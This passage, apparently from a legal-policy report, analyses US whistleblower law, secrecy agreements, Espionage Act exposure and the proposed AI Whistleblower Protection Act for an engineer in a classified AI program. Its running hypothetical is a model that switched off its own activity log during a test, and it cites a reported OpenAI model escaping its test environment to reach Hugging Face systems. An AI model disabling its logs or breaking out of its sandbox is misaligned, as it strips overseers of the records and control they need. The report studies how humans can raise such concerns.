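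GAO's findings partly support the view that inspectors general are not accountable enough. But a president who removes them without giving specific reasons makes them more accountable to him, which does little to help someone complaining about his officials. The removals cannot explain the poor record on reprisal, because the count of one in 190 dates from years earlier. Agency heads could also refuse the recommendations of even fully independent inspectors general.

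Congress could forbid the president to remove inspectors general without good cause. Supporters think this would protect inspectors general from political pressure, while opponents fear it would also protect poor performers. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear what options Congress still has after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the firing of a Federal Trade Commission member.

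### Letting someone else decide

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, wants independent adjudicators, rather than the agencies, to make the final decision on retaliation complaints and to have the power to grant relief. Its *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* argues that protections are "toothless" as long as the organization that allowed the retaliation also decides whether to correct it.

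The security objections are strongest against ordinary jury trials. To prove that her managers had a motive to punish her, the engineer might need to show what the model did, how serious it was, and who knew. Jurors normally lack clearances, and the company or agency might settle a weak claim to keep these details out of court. Agencies also need to cut off access quickly when they suspect a leak. If a judge could restore a clearance, the government might have to share secrets with someone it distrusted in good faith.

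These objections are weaker if a judge or a cleared tribunal hears the case without a jury. Federal judges already handle classified evidence in criminal trials under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980. A tribunal could also decide only whether officials had retaliated, and award lost pay or a comparable unclassified job without restoring anyone's access. The engineer would still lose her place in the project, but the agency would have to compensate her if her managers had retaliated. Some claims would still be impossible to try safely, and a false accusation could still tie up a secret program's staff for months.

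A smaller change would raise the agency's burden of proof in clearance cases to the "clear and convincing" standard that already applies to firings. That would remove one incentive to act against a worker's clearance instead of firing her. The objection is that officials would have to keep trusting people they had serious but unproven doubts about. A compromise would keep the present standard for deciding whether the worker regains access and apply the higher one to deciding whether she receives compensation.

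### Exposing a whistleblower's identity

Reprisal is harder if managers do not know who complained. An inspector general may not name an employee who complains unless she consents, disclosure is unavoidable in an investigation, or the disclosure is to a Justice Department official deciding whether to prosecute. But DeVine points out that these rules bind only the inspector general, so they do not stop members of Congress or journalists from publishing a name they learn.

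In 2022 the Senate intelligence committee proposed treating the deliberate exposure of a whistleblower's identity as reprisal. According to the Congressional Research Service, S. 4503 would have let the whistleblower sue after completing the administrative process. In March 2024, DeVine still listed as an open question what recourse an exposed whistleblower should have.

POGO's broader version would forbid officials to knowingly or willfully reveal a whistleblower's identity without consent, whereas the Senate committee's ban applied only to disclosures made in reprisal. Under the committee's ban, an official could say that he named the engineer by way of explanation or to defend the project, and she would have trouble proving that he meant to punish her.

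A broad ban on sharing complainants' names could interfere with legitimate work. Security officers may need to share a name if they suspect that a complainant also leaked secrets, and an accused manager may need to know who is accusing him in order to respond. Exceptions for both would be reasonable, as long as recipients cannot pass the name on. Punishing journalists would raise serious First Amendment problems, but neither proposal would do so.

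Even a strict ban might do little for the engineer, because if only three people were present when the model switched off its log, her managers could work out from the complaint who made it. A rule against trying to identify a complainant would suit her case better than a rule against naming one, but it would be harder to enforce, because a manager who already knows who ran the test can identify her without asking anyone.

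## Secrecy agreements and disclosure to the public

Most of the limits on what the engineer may say come from the secrecy agreements she signed before she saw the model. The government can enforce these agreements as contracts in civil court. It can also prosecute her under criminal laws that apply whether or not she signed anything.

### What a cleared worker signs

Everyone with access to classified information signs Standard Form 312, the Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement. Nearly 5 million cleared people had to sign it around the time of its 2013 revision, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*. The signer promises to share classified information only with people she has confirmed are authorized to receive it. She also accepts that a court may block a disclosure in advance, and that the government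 may take any money she earns from an unauthorized one. Under *SF 312*, these duties apply while she has access and "at all times thereafter", unless the government releases her in writing. A regulation reproduced by FindLaw lets agencies require contractors to use the government's standard secrecy forms, so she would almost certainly sign the form in all three variants.

Intelligence agencies require additional forms. According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026), a new NSA employee also signs the agency's Security Agreement and Form 4414, which covers intelligence kept in restricted compartments. For each compartment she enters later, she usually acknowledges an electronic "brief sheet" written by the office in charge of it. Under NSA policy, these agreements oblige her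 for life to protect the information and to report any unauthorized disclosure. She may not confirm or deny information about the NSA without approval, even if it is already public. If the engineer learned that a colleague had leaked the story of the missing log to a newspaper, she would have to report the leak and could not, without approval, tell the reporter whether the story was true.

Staff must submit anything they want to publish for prepublication review, in which officials check the text for classified information. Under Form 4414, this duty covers even fiction, and the agency has 30 working days to respond.

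In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing to the agency for review before publication. Frank Snepp had published a book about the agency's work in South Vietnam without submitting it. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but the Court held that he had breached his duty to the agency and that his proceeds belonged to the government. In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), a federal appeals court rejected five former officials' broader challenge to prepublication review.

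Prepublication review leaves the engineer a lawful way to speak in public. She could submit an essay that argues no government should approve a model that can disable its own logs, without mentioning the incident. But the reviewers would work for the government she was criticizing, and they might decide that such an essay, from someone with her job, implicitly reveals the incident.

### The notice that agreements must carry

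Almost every year since 1988, Congress has barred agencies from spending money to implement or enforce a nondisclosure agreement that lacks a notice about whistleblower rights. The notice states that the agreement does not change employees' existing rights to communicate with Congress or to report wrongdoing, or a substantial and specific danger, to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel. It creates no new rights, and it does not explain how to make a complaint or whether the law will protect an employee in her particular case.

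The NSA's inspector general reported on August 18, 2026 that investigators had found five of the agency's own nondisclosure agreements, and none contained the full notice. The Security Agreement had some older wording about whistleblowers, and the other four had none. Five more documents implied a duty of secrecy without being called nondisclosure agreements, and they also lacked the notice, as did the template for the compartment sheets. There may be more faulty agreements, because the NSA could not produce a list of its agreements and no office was responsible for them all.

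The agency had not made the necessary changes, even though Senator Chuck Grassley had asked about its compliance and the inspector general's whistleblower coordinator had warned it of possible problems. Government Executive's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that the agency has now agreed to correct the forms and planned to make its chief of staff responsible for compliance. Similarly, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Anti-gag Clauses* found that the commission had not given some long-serving employees the legally required notice of their rights.

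The omission probably matters less at the NSA than it appears, because SF 312 and Form 4414 both carry the current notice and employees take whistleblower training every year. But the engineer would sign the compartment sheet last, just before joining the project, and it mentions the project's secrets most directly. She could easily think that it overrides the other agreements.

Company staff may get a weaker notice. The spending law lets agencies write different agreements for people who do intelligence work but are not government employees. Those agreements only have to make clear that they do not bar disclosures to Congress or authorized officials that are essential to reporting a "substantial violation of law". If the engineer in variant C worked on a model for the NSA, her agreement could leave out any mention of reporting dangers. The missing log broke no law, so she might conclude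 that she could not report it.

GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (March 2026) offers some evidence that such wording affects behavior. GAO interviewed specialists from six organizations that help whistleblowers or advise employers. Most said that unclear or overly restrictive agreements can discourage reports, even when a court would not enforce them, because employees may not know they are unenforceable.

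These are informed opinions about private companies, and GAO did not measure how many reports the agreements prevented. The effect could well be stronger in classified work, where a worker who is unsure what her agreement allows may fear prison. She may also be unable to show a compartment's agreement to a lawyer of her choice.

The Securities and Exchange Commission can penalize a company whose agreements impede reports to the commission, and GAO notes that one penalty reached $18 million. The NSA faces no such penalty, and its inspector general could only recommend that the agency fix its forms.

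### A secrecy form for the whole government

In May 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) proposed a standard nondisclosure agreement that would also cover unclassified information. OPM's *Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2026) defined the covered information broadly enough to include internal agency operations and any "pre-decisional or deliberative material" that was not public and that the law did not allow employees to disclose. OPM argued that leaks had endangered federal agents and troops. It cited advance disclosures about immigration raids and a military operation in Venezuela, and the release of personal details of about 4,500 Immigration and Customs Enforcement employees.

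Protect Democracy (2026) objected that employees would censor themselves rather than risk punishment, and that inspectors general and Congress would learn less as a result. OPM said the agreement only recorded duties employees already had and preserved lawful whistleblowing. If so, the agreement seems unlikely to stop people who were already willing to break those duties. It might still deter cautious employees who were unsure what they could report.

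OPM issued a milder version in December after receiving more than 31,000 comments. The form is now a certification instead of a contract, and OPM dropped a rule that would have bound employees for five years after they left (Scott, 2026, *Over 31,000 Public Comments Later, Federal Employee Disclosure Form Still Draws Criticism*). Agencies can choose whether to use the form, but they can make signing it a condition of access to sensitive information, and may reassign or fire employees who need that access for their jobs but refuse to sign (WDBO, 2026, *Trump administration lets agencies offer nondisclosure certification*). Lawyers still expected the form to discourage whistleblowers (Wagner, 2026, *OPM finalizes NDA, albeit with concessions*).

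The form would add little to the engineer's duties concerning the model, since SF 312 already covers classified facts. But it could make her more reluctant to discuss unclassified facts, such as a cut to the number of testers or a deadline that left too little time for safety work.

Two House Democrats, Eugene Vindman and Suhas Subramanyam, responded to the proposal in August with the Federal Worker Protection Act, H.R. 10198. It would require a statement of whistleblower rights beside every signature line. An employee punished for breaking an agreement by making a protected disclosure could sue in federal district court, according to Government Executive's *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* (2026). The Office of Special Counsel would review each agreement within 60 days, before an agency could use it, and publish it in a register. FedManager's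 *House Democrats Move to Block Federal Worker NDA Restrictions* reports that independent inspectors general would also have to certify agreements.

These checks might have caught the NSA's faulty forms. But a public register would be difficult for special access programs, because even the name of a compartment may be secret. The right to sue would not help an engineer who gave classified facts to a reporter, because that disclosure would not be protected. Wagner (2026), in *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge*, reports on another bill, introduced in November, that would deny OPM the money to carry out its plan. Both bills will lapse if this Congress ends without passing them.

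### Prosecution for telling a reporter

Suppose the engineer ignores her agreements and tells a journalist about the missing log. The main law she could be prosecuted under is the Espionage Act of 1917, especially section 793 of title 18, which forbids willfully giving information "relating to the national defense" to anyone not entitled to receive it. Each offense carries a maximum sentence of ten years. Prosecutors do not have to show that she meant to help a foreign country.

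Congress passed the act before the modern classification system existed, so section 793 does not mention classified information. Courts have read "national defense" broadly, though they generally require that the government kept the information closely held. If the engineer only describes the test from memory, prosecutors also have to prove she had reason to believe that the information could harm the United States or help a foreign nation. They do not have to prove this if she hands over a document, so giving the reporter her test report would be riskier than talking to him.

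Section 798 also forbids disclosing classified information about communications intelligence, which might include a model that analyzes intercepted messages for the NSA. Under section 1924, a staff member could face up to five years in prison for taking classified documents home without permission and intending to keep them there, even if she never showed them to anyone.

The courts settled in the 1980s that section 793 covers leaks to the press. Samuel Morison, a Navy intelligence analyst, leaked satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction to a magazine. He argued that Congress had meant the section to punish only spies, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morison* (1988). The section's wording could also cover an outside AI researcher or a journalist who passed the information on, although a prosecution for publishing it would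 raise serious First Amendment questions.

American law has no public-interest defense, which would let a jury acquit someone because the public needed to know. Judges have generally treated a leaker's good motives as irrelevant to guilt. The engineer might therefore not be allowed to tell the jury that the danger was real or that an inspector general had ignored her. She could raise these points at sentencing, but the judge would not have to reduce her sentence.

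Using official channels before going to the press does not protect a worker from prosecution. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, took concerns about a surveillance program to the Defense Department's inspector general and to congressional staff before he talked to a reporter. He was charged in 2010 with offenses that included illegally keeping national defense information. Prosecutors dropped those charges the next year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and received probation. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor who mailed a news outlet one classified report about Russian attacks on American election systems, was sentenced to 63 months in prison in 2018.

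Most leakers never go to trial. In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), the legal scholar David Pozen argues that the government tolerates many leaks because its own senior officials find them useful. That tolerance is unlikely to extend to an engineer who discloses a test her managers want kept secret, and she would be easy to identify if only three people were present.

### Why MacLean's victory would not help her

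The most encouraging Supreme Court case for whistleblowers who go public is *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). Robert MacLean guarded flights as an armed federal air marshal. In July 2003, shortly after a briefing about a new hijacking plot, his agency canceled overnight missions from Las Vegas. He complained to a supervisor and to the inspector general's office, and when that had no effect, he told a television reporter. After members of Congress criticized the decision, the agency reversed it within about a day. It fired him in 2006 after learning he was the source.

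MacLean's position resembles the engineer's. He was worried about a danger and tried official channels before going to the press. But the information he disclosed was unclassified, though his agency's regulations prohibited its release.

Section 2302 denies protection to public disclosures that are "specifically prohibited by law". The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that an agency's own regulation does not count as a "law" for this purpose. If it did, agencies could defeat whistleblower protection by writing rules against disclosure.

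That reasoning does not help with classified facts because a second exception in section 2302 denies protection for public disclosures of information that an executive order requires officials to keep secret for national defense or foreign affairs. The classification system rests on such an order, so the engineer in variant B would be unprotected if she told a reporter about a classified test. She would also be unprotected in variants A and C, because the laws for intelligence staff and contractors protect only reports to listed recipients, and the press is not on their lists.

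The decision could still help the engineer in variant B if she disclosed unclassified facts. If she told a newspaper that the project had halved its testing team, she could argue that OPM's new form is no more a "law" than the regulation in MacLean's case. She would have to show that the cut created a substantial and specific danger, and that no statute prohibited her from disclosing the cut.

### How Canada and the United Kingdom treat similar disclosures

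Section 15 of Canada's Foreign Interference and Security of Information Act gives people permanently bound to secrecy, such as intelligence staff, a public-interest defense under strict conditions. The defendant must have acted to reveal an offense she reasonably believed someone had committed, or was about to commit, while working for the government. The public interest in disclosure must also outweigh the interest in secrecy. A judge considers how serious the offense was, how much harm the disclosure risked, and whether the defendant revealed more than necessary.

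Before going public, a whistleblower normally has to raise the matter with the head of their department or the deputy attorney general, and then with an independent review agency. They may go public if neither responds within a reasonable time. They can skip these steps if disclosure is necessary to avoid death or grievous bodily harm.

Even for a dangerous AI model, this exception removes only the duty to try official channels first. The engineer would still need to reveal an offense, and approving the model was not one. Canadian law would protect her better than American law if her managers had criminally falsified the test results, but it would not protect her for warning about a lawful decision.

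The United Kingdom's Official Secrets Act 1989 has no public-interest defense. To convict an engineer at a British intelligence agency, prosecutors would not have to show that her disclosure did any harm, but for an engineer at a defense contractor, they would have to show that it was damaging or likely to be. The maximum sentence is two years, far below the American maximum.

In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, refused to create a public-interest defense for David Shayler, a former MI5 officer. The judges reasoned that he could have asked for permission to disclose and challenged a refusal in court. In 2020, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended creating such a defense and an independent commissioner to receive concerns. Parliament added neither when it passed the National Security Act 2023.

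### The argument for going public anyway

A disclosure can be illegal and still be morally right. The case for one in extreme circumstances has five steps:

1. Governments keep secrets on the public's behalf, so the duty of secrecy depends on secrecy serving the public.
2. Secrecy does not serve the public when it hides a grave danger from people who could prevent it.
3. Every authorized channel has failed, so nobody with lawful access is going to act.
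4. Disclosure would probably reduce the danger, and by more than the harm it would cause.
5. A person may break a promise, and the law, when nothing less would prevent a much greater harm.

If all five hold, the engineer may go public. The first is widely accepted, at least in a democracy. The fifth is harder to accept, because the government could not share secrets with anyone if each worker felt free to break her promise whenever she judged it best. To meet this objection, the argument is limited to cases in which the danger is grave and the channels have failed.

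The argument for public disclosure can apply even when no one has committed a crime. In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015), the philosopher Candice Delmas calls unauthorized disclosure a form of political vigilantism, but thinks it can be justified when it is suitably limited and reveals something the public ought to know and debate. A secret decision to use an AI model that evades the records kept of its activity could plausibly meet that second condition.

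The engineer's case depends largely on what counts as a channel failing. If an inspector general examines the incident, finds good safeguards, and rejects her complaint, the channel has worked, even if she disagrees with the result. It has failed if her complaint sits unread for eight months because nobody sends security instructions. Before going public, she should also use the last lawful option under the 1998 Act, which is to tell members of the intelligence committees that her complaint exists.

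The hardest cases fall between these. An inspector general might find a second record that the model cannot reach, but be unable to tell the engineer about it because she is not authorized to access that compartment. She would then have no way to know whether the decision was sound or a cover-up.

### Sagar's reply

In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political theorist Rahul Sagar argues that an insider usually sees only part of a secret program, so she may mistake a justified decision for an abuse. Officials who see more may have reasons they cannot share with her. Voters also did not choose her to decide which secrets the country should keep, and they cannot easily hold her to account if she is wrong.

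Sagar accepts some unauthorized disclosures because judges and legislators often depend on the executive branch for the information they need to check it, so leaks may be the only way some abuses come to light. But he argues that a disclosure should reveal an abuse of authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, and not do disproportionate harm to national security. It should also go no further than necessary, and the whistleblower should identify herself so that others can judge her motives.

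The engineer would struggle to meet the first two conditions. Her managers may have made a reckless decision, but a good-faith mistake is not obviously an abuse of authority. A single test result is also not clear and convincing evidence that the model is dangerous. Her knowledge of the wider project is especially limited if she works in a special access program, since she may not know who will use the model or what it will be able to control.

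Still, a program that divides its staff into compartments can leave everyone with a partial view, including the engineer's managers. Its leaders may know less about the model's behavior than she does. She is well placed to report that the log stopped and that nobody has found out why, but badly placed to weigh the risk against the harm from a delay. Sagar's point is therefore a strong reason to take her facts to someone with wider access, but a weaker reason to stay silent if everyone with that access refuses to look.

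Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) argues that when any one member of a group can act alone, the one most likely to act is the one who most overestimates the benefits. Suppose 50 people know about the incident, disclosure would be a mistake, and each person has an independent 2% chance of wrongly thinking it justified. The chance that at least one of them leaks is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Before she acts, the engineer should ask why colleagues who know the same facts have kept quiet. But if they are silent because they fear prison, their silence is weak evidence that the model is safe.

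### When the warning could spread the danger

The fourth step of the argument is harder for AI than it was for air travel, because the engineer's disclosure could spread knowledge that nobody can take back. MacLean's disclosure gave potential hijackers useful information, but the agency could remove the risk by putting the marshals back on the flights.

How much technical knowledge a disclosure would spread depends on what the whistleblower reveals. She would reveal almost none if she said only that a government model switched off its logging during a test and that managers approved the model without finding the cause. Revealing the conditions that triggered the behavior would be more dangerous, because other developers could reproduce it and a foreign intelligence service could try to trigger it while staff were using the model. The full test report might also expose how the project trains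 and monitors its models.

The safest version of the disclosure is also the least convincing, because a reporter who has only the engineer's word cannot easily check the story, and the government could refuse to comment or call it misleading. The engineer would then feel pressure to prove her claim by releasing the details she had meant to protect.

Even the short version could do harm by confirming that the project exists and has built a capable model. A rival government might respond by speeding up its own program and cutting safety tests. However, project leaders could make this objection to almost any disclosure, so it cannot be decisive by itself. It is stronger if the project is unknown, and weaker if foreign governments have already noticed its purchases of chips and electricity.

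In the original case, the engineer should not go public. She has one unexplained test, she does not know how the project will use the model, and she has not exhausted the lawful channels. Her case for going public would be much stronger if the fault kept recurring, the model could change software on military networks, and both an inspector general and the committees had refused to examine it. A brief public warning without technical details could then be justified, but releasing the test report would still be very hard to defend, and she could go to prison for either.

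## What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would change

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would be the first federal whistleblower law written for people who build AI. Its sponsors designed it with commercial companies in mind. In a classified program, it would help some company staff but probably not government employees, and it would not change the rules on secrecy and clearances.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

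Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, even though refusing put at risk nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had offered him little help, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

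The same year, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the agreements (Office of Senator Grassley, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In May 2025 he introduced the AI whistleblower bill (U.S. Senate, *S. 1792*, 2025) with two other Republicans and three Democrats, including Chris Coons. The Office of Senator Coons (2025) argued that AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage staff from telling the federal government, including Congress, what they know. More than 20 advocacy groups have backed the bill.

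Sayidali and her co-authors illustrate the gap in whistleblower protection with a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government agency. Federal whistleblower laws for private-sector workers mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and they generally don't cover warnings about AI safety.

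### What a worker could report

The U.S. Senate and House versions of the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) have the same text. They would bar employers from firing, demoting, threatening, blacklisting or otherwise punishing a worker for reporting an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The worker would need only a reasonable belief that she had seen one.

The Act defines an AI security vulnerability as a lapse in security that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or other means. The worker does not have to show that a theft is likely or that it would hurt anyone. An engineer could meet this test just by reporting that the project kept its model weights on a poorly guarded server.

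The missing log might also qualify. If security officers use the same log to see who has copied the weights, a model that can switch it off makes the weights more vulnerable to theft. This argument fails if the log records only what the model does in tests.

The Act would define an "AI violation" as either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. The engineer would have to rely on the second definition, because nobody broke a law. The danger can be to national security as well as to public health or safety, which improves on current law. A model that quietly corrupted intelligence reports would count as a national security danger, but the engineer would still have to show that a harm with no precedent is substantial and specific.

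Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis from two nonprofits that support the bill, object to the words about failing to respond. They argue that no other federal whistleblower law has such a phrase and that courts would need years to settle its meaning. A whistleblower would have to address both whether the danger exists and whether the employer's response was inadequate. The employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. The engineer's managers, for example, could point out that they read her account before approving the model.

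The wording also creates a timing problem, though no court has considered it. When the engineer first tells her managers about the log, nobody has yet failed to respond. If they demoted her that afternoon, they could argue that she had reported a danger but not a failure to respond to one. She could answer that running the model without a second record was already such a failure, but she should not have to win that argument to be protected for reporting the danger.

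The drafters may have included the phrase because almost any very capable model poses some danger, and they wanted to protect complaints about what a company does rather than complaints that the technology exists. The reasonable-belief standard also softens the double burden, since the engineer could be wrong about whether the response was adequate and still be protected. Still, Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase, and Congress would lose little by doing so, because the words "substantial and specific" already exclude general fears about AI.

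The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They may report to a regulator, the attorney general, a law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate, but the list does not include the press. They may also testify or help in an official investigation.

### From the Labor Department to a jury

A worker who suffered reprisal could complain to the Labor Department, which would follow the procedure Congress created for airline workers. She would have to show that her whistleblowing was a contributing factor in the reprisal. Her employer would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. These burdens of proof already apply when an intelligence agency fires a whistleblower. If the department reached no final decision within 180 days, and the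 worker had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal district court and ask for a jury.

The bill allows a worker to sue up to six years after the reprisal, or three years after she learned the important facts, with an outer limit of ten years. But she must first complain to the Labor Department, and the airline procedure gives workers only 90 days to do that. The bill sets no other deadline for the complaint, so the 90 days would apparently apply. A worker who knew only about the six-year limit could miss the complaint deadline and lose her right to sue.

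If a company demoted the engineer on April 1, she would have until June 30 to file a complaint. If she filed it that same day, she could go to court starting September 28. A trial would take longer, but an NSA employee pursuing a clearance case under current rules might wait three years for a recommendation that the agency head can decline.

A worker who won a retaliation case would get her job back with the seniority she would have had, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and her employer could not force her into arbitration first.

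### Is a federal agency an "employer"?

The bill applies to any "employer", which it defines as any "person" who pays the worker and is engaged in commerce or in an activity affecting commerce. Its examples include officers, contractors, companies and partnerships, but no government agency.

No court or scholar appears to have considered whether this definition covers a federal agency, but it probably does not. Courts presume that "person" in a federal statute excludes the government unless Congress indicates otherwise. The Supreme Court applied that presumption in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), holding that a federal agency was not a "person" who could challenge a patent in certain administrative proceedings. Congress must also clearly waive the government's immunity before anyone can sue the government for money, and the bill contains no waiver.

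The bill's committee referrals support the same conclusion. The Senate sent it to the committee on health, education and labor, and the House to the committee on education and the workforce. Neither committee oversees intelligence or the civil service.

A lawyer for the engineer could point to the definition of an AI system, which covers AI built into an "agency business process". That phrase weakly suggests that the drafters had government in mind at some point, but it describes the technology, not who must obey the ban. The engineer might also try to sue her manager personally, since an "officer" or "employee" can count as an employer. He would reply that the government pays her salary.

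Congress could settle the question by adding federal agencies to the definition and waiving their immunity. It would then have to decide how the new right fits with section 2302 and section 3234 (the law for intelligence staff). Complaints under both sections go elsewhere.

### Classified facts and clearances

The bill protects only a "lawful act". This is a modest condition for company secrets, since breaking a confidentiality agreement is not usually a crime and the bill forbids contracts that take away the rights it grants. The condition matters much more for classified information, because giving the test report to someone with no right to see it may be an offense under the Espionage Act. If so, the bill would not protect the engineer from being fired for it.

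The ban on waivers seems unlikely to override SF 312, the secrecy agreement that cleared workers sign, even though that agreement is a contract. The ban preserves only the rights that the bill creates, and those rights cover only lawful acts. A cleared worker's duty of secrecy also rests on criminal statutes and an executive order, which would still apply without the agreement.

The list of recipients could therefore mislead a cleared worker. It includes "any Member of Congress", but the bill provides no procedure for giving a member classified information, and it does not mention the 1998 Act, which has one. An engineer who relied on the list and described the test to her own senator could lose her job and clearance, and possibly go to prison.

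The list also leaves out inspectors general, who usually receive classified complaints. Some of their offices employ criminal investigators, so one could reasonably argue that an inspector general's office counts as a "law enforcement agency". The drafters could have removed the doubt by adding inspectors general to the list.

The Labor Department would have trouble with these cases as well. Its investigators might not be allowed into a special access program, so the engineer would have to leave classified facts out of her complaint. She could say that she reported a safety fault and that her company demoted her a month later. But the department would also have to decide whether she reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific, which is hard to judge without knowing what the model did.

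The bill does not mention security clearances. In variant C it would restrain the engineer's company but not the officials who control her clearance, so they could still revoke it and give the company a lawful reason to fire her. Even an order to give her the job back would not help much if she could not enter the building without a clearance.

### The engineer's case under the bill

If the reading of "employer" above is right, the Act would give the engineer no new protection in variant A, where she works at the NSA, or in variant B, where she is an Energy Department civil servant, and she would have to rely on existing law.

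The bill would cover an employee of a contractor that operates an Energy Department laboratory, because the contractor is a "person" in the ordinary legal sense and the work affects commerce. She can already take a reprisal case to a jury under the law for civilian contractors. The bill would add double back pay, protect her if she reports dangers to national security, and give her a second place to file a complaint, outside the Energy Department, which funds the laboratory.

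In variant C, an engineer on an ordinary defense contract would gain much the same. But if her company's customer is the NSA, she cannot sue today, because the existing contractor laws exclude intelligence work. The AI whistleblower bill has no such exclusion, so on a plain reading she could take her company to court. That would be the largest change the bill makes for anyone in a classified program.

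The sponsors probably did not intend this. Her company could argue that Congress dealt with intelligence contractors separately in section 3234 and would not have changed course without saying so. The government could also invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court and sometimes ends a case. A federal appeals court dismissed a CIA officer's race discrimination suit on that ground in *Sterling v. Tenet* (2005). If the engineer's case went to trial, the jury could hear that she complained and lost her job, but the privilege might keep the log out of evidence.

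Her protection could also depend on whom she told. Company engineers in a classified program often take daily direction from government officials. The bill covers reports to a company supervisor, but the NSA official who runs the project does not work for her employer and is not obviously a regulator. If she reported the missing log only to him, she might not be covered.

If that official then told her company to fire her, the bill would give her a claim against the company but not against him. In May 2026, the Senate passed a separate bill on reprisals ordered by federal employees, S. 4631, according to congress.wiki (2026). It has the same title as S. 874 except for the year.

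### What critics want to add

The most detailed criticism comes from the bill's supporters. Gitau and colleagues are especially concerned about outside testers. AI companies let independent organizations examine their models before release, often under unpaid partnerships. A researcher at such an organization may see that a company has reported only its best results. Because she is neither the company's employee nor its contractor, the bill would not stop the company from punishing her for speaking up, for instance by ending her access. The critics want the bill to protect anyone to whom a company grants access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

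Congress had this problem with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protected employees of publicly traded companies who reported fraud. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary, and Congress had to amend the law. A state AI project could produce similar disputes if a scientist from an agency or a university tested a company's model. The wider definition might cover many people who used a system only briefly, though the requirement of a written agreement limits this.

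Another gap is that the bill does not explicitly count equity as back pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures showing median pay for an Anthropic engineer of about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57% of it in equity. If half of her pay is equity and a court counts only cash, double back pay for a year comes to $557,000, so the doubling only makes up for the equity she lost that year. It would not replace several years of unvested shares, and courts disagree about whether such shares count as pay. The bill allows compensatory damages and "any other appropriate remedy", so a judge might include the shares, but an engineer deciding whether to speak cannot rely on that. The critics would write equity into the definition of back pay.

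This matters only for company staff, because civil servants have no shares to lose. In a program that employs both, a government engineer could lose a promotion for raising a concern, while a company engineer who raised the same concern could lose a million dollars.

The ban on waivers has a different weakness, because it helps a worker only after she has spoken, and a broad agreement may keep her from speaking at all. Gitau and colleagues propose making it illegal to discourage protected reports, as the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule does. The NSA forms that lacked the required notice show why this would be useful in secret programs, but the proposed ban would apply to "employers" and so would probably not cover the agency either.

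They also want a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is reprisal unless the employer proves otherwise. Sayidali and her co-authors describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The presumption would put the burden of proof on the company, which holds most of the records. It would also give a worker who expected to be fired for good reasons a motive to file a report first.

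Several other proposals would matter less in a classified program:

- Protection for workers on visas would help many company researchers, but the government normally gives clearances only to citizens.
- Fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue would frighten a company, while an agency has no revenue to lose.
- Prison terms for managers who retaliate could deter them, though they might also make managers afraid to discipline a poor worker who had once complained.
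- Protection for telling the public, if official channels had failed or danger was imminent, would expressly exclude classified information.

Even the bill's most ambitious critics, in other words, would leave the engineer with no protected way to speak publicly about the test.

Employers could complain that the bill is too broad. Its definition of AI includes any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task", which could describe much ordinary software. An "AI violation" includes any breach of federal law committed while developing or using AI, so an accountant who reported unpaid overtime at an AI company might be protected. The bill excludes common products that contain AI, such as word processors, but it could still cover a company that uses a chatbot for customer service.

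The Act's definition of AI is broad, but the harm from this seems limited. Reports go to officials or managers, who can ignore trivial ones. Many workers who report breaches of federal law already have some protection under a patchwork of other statutes. A narrower definition would also let employers dispute whether a particular model counts as AI before anyone examined the reprisal.

### The defense bill and the rival drafts

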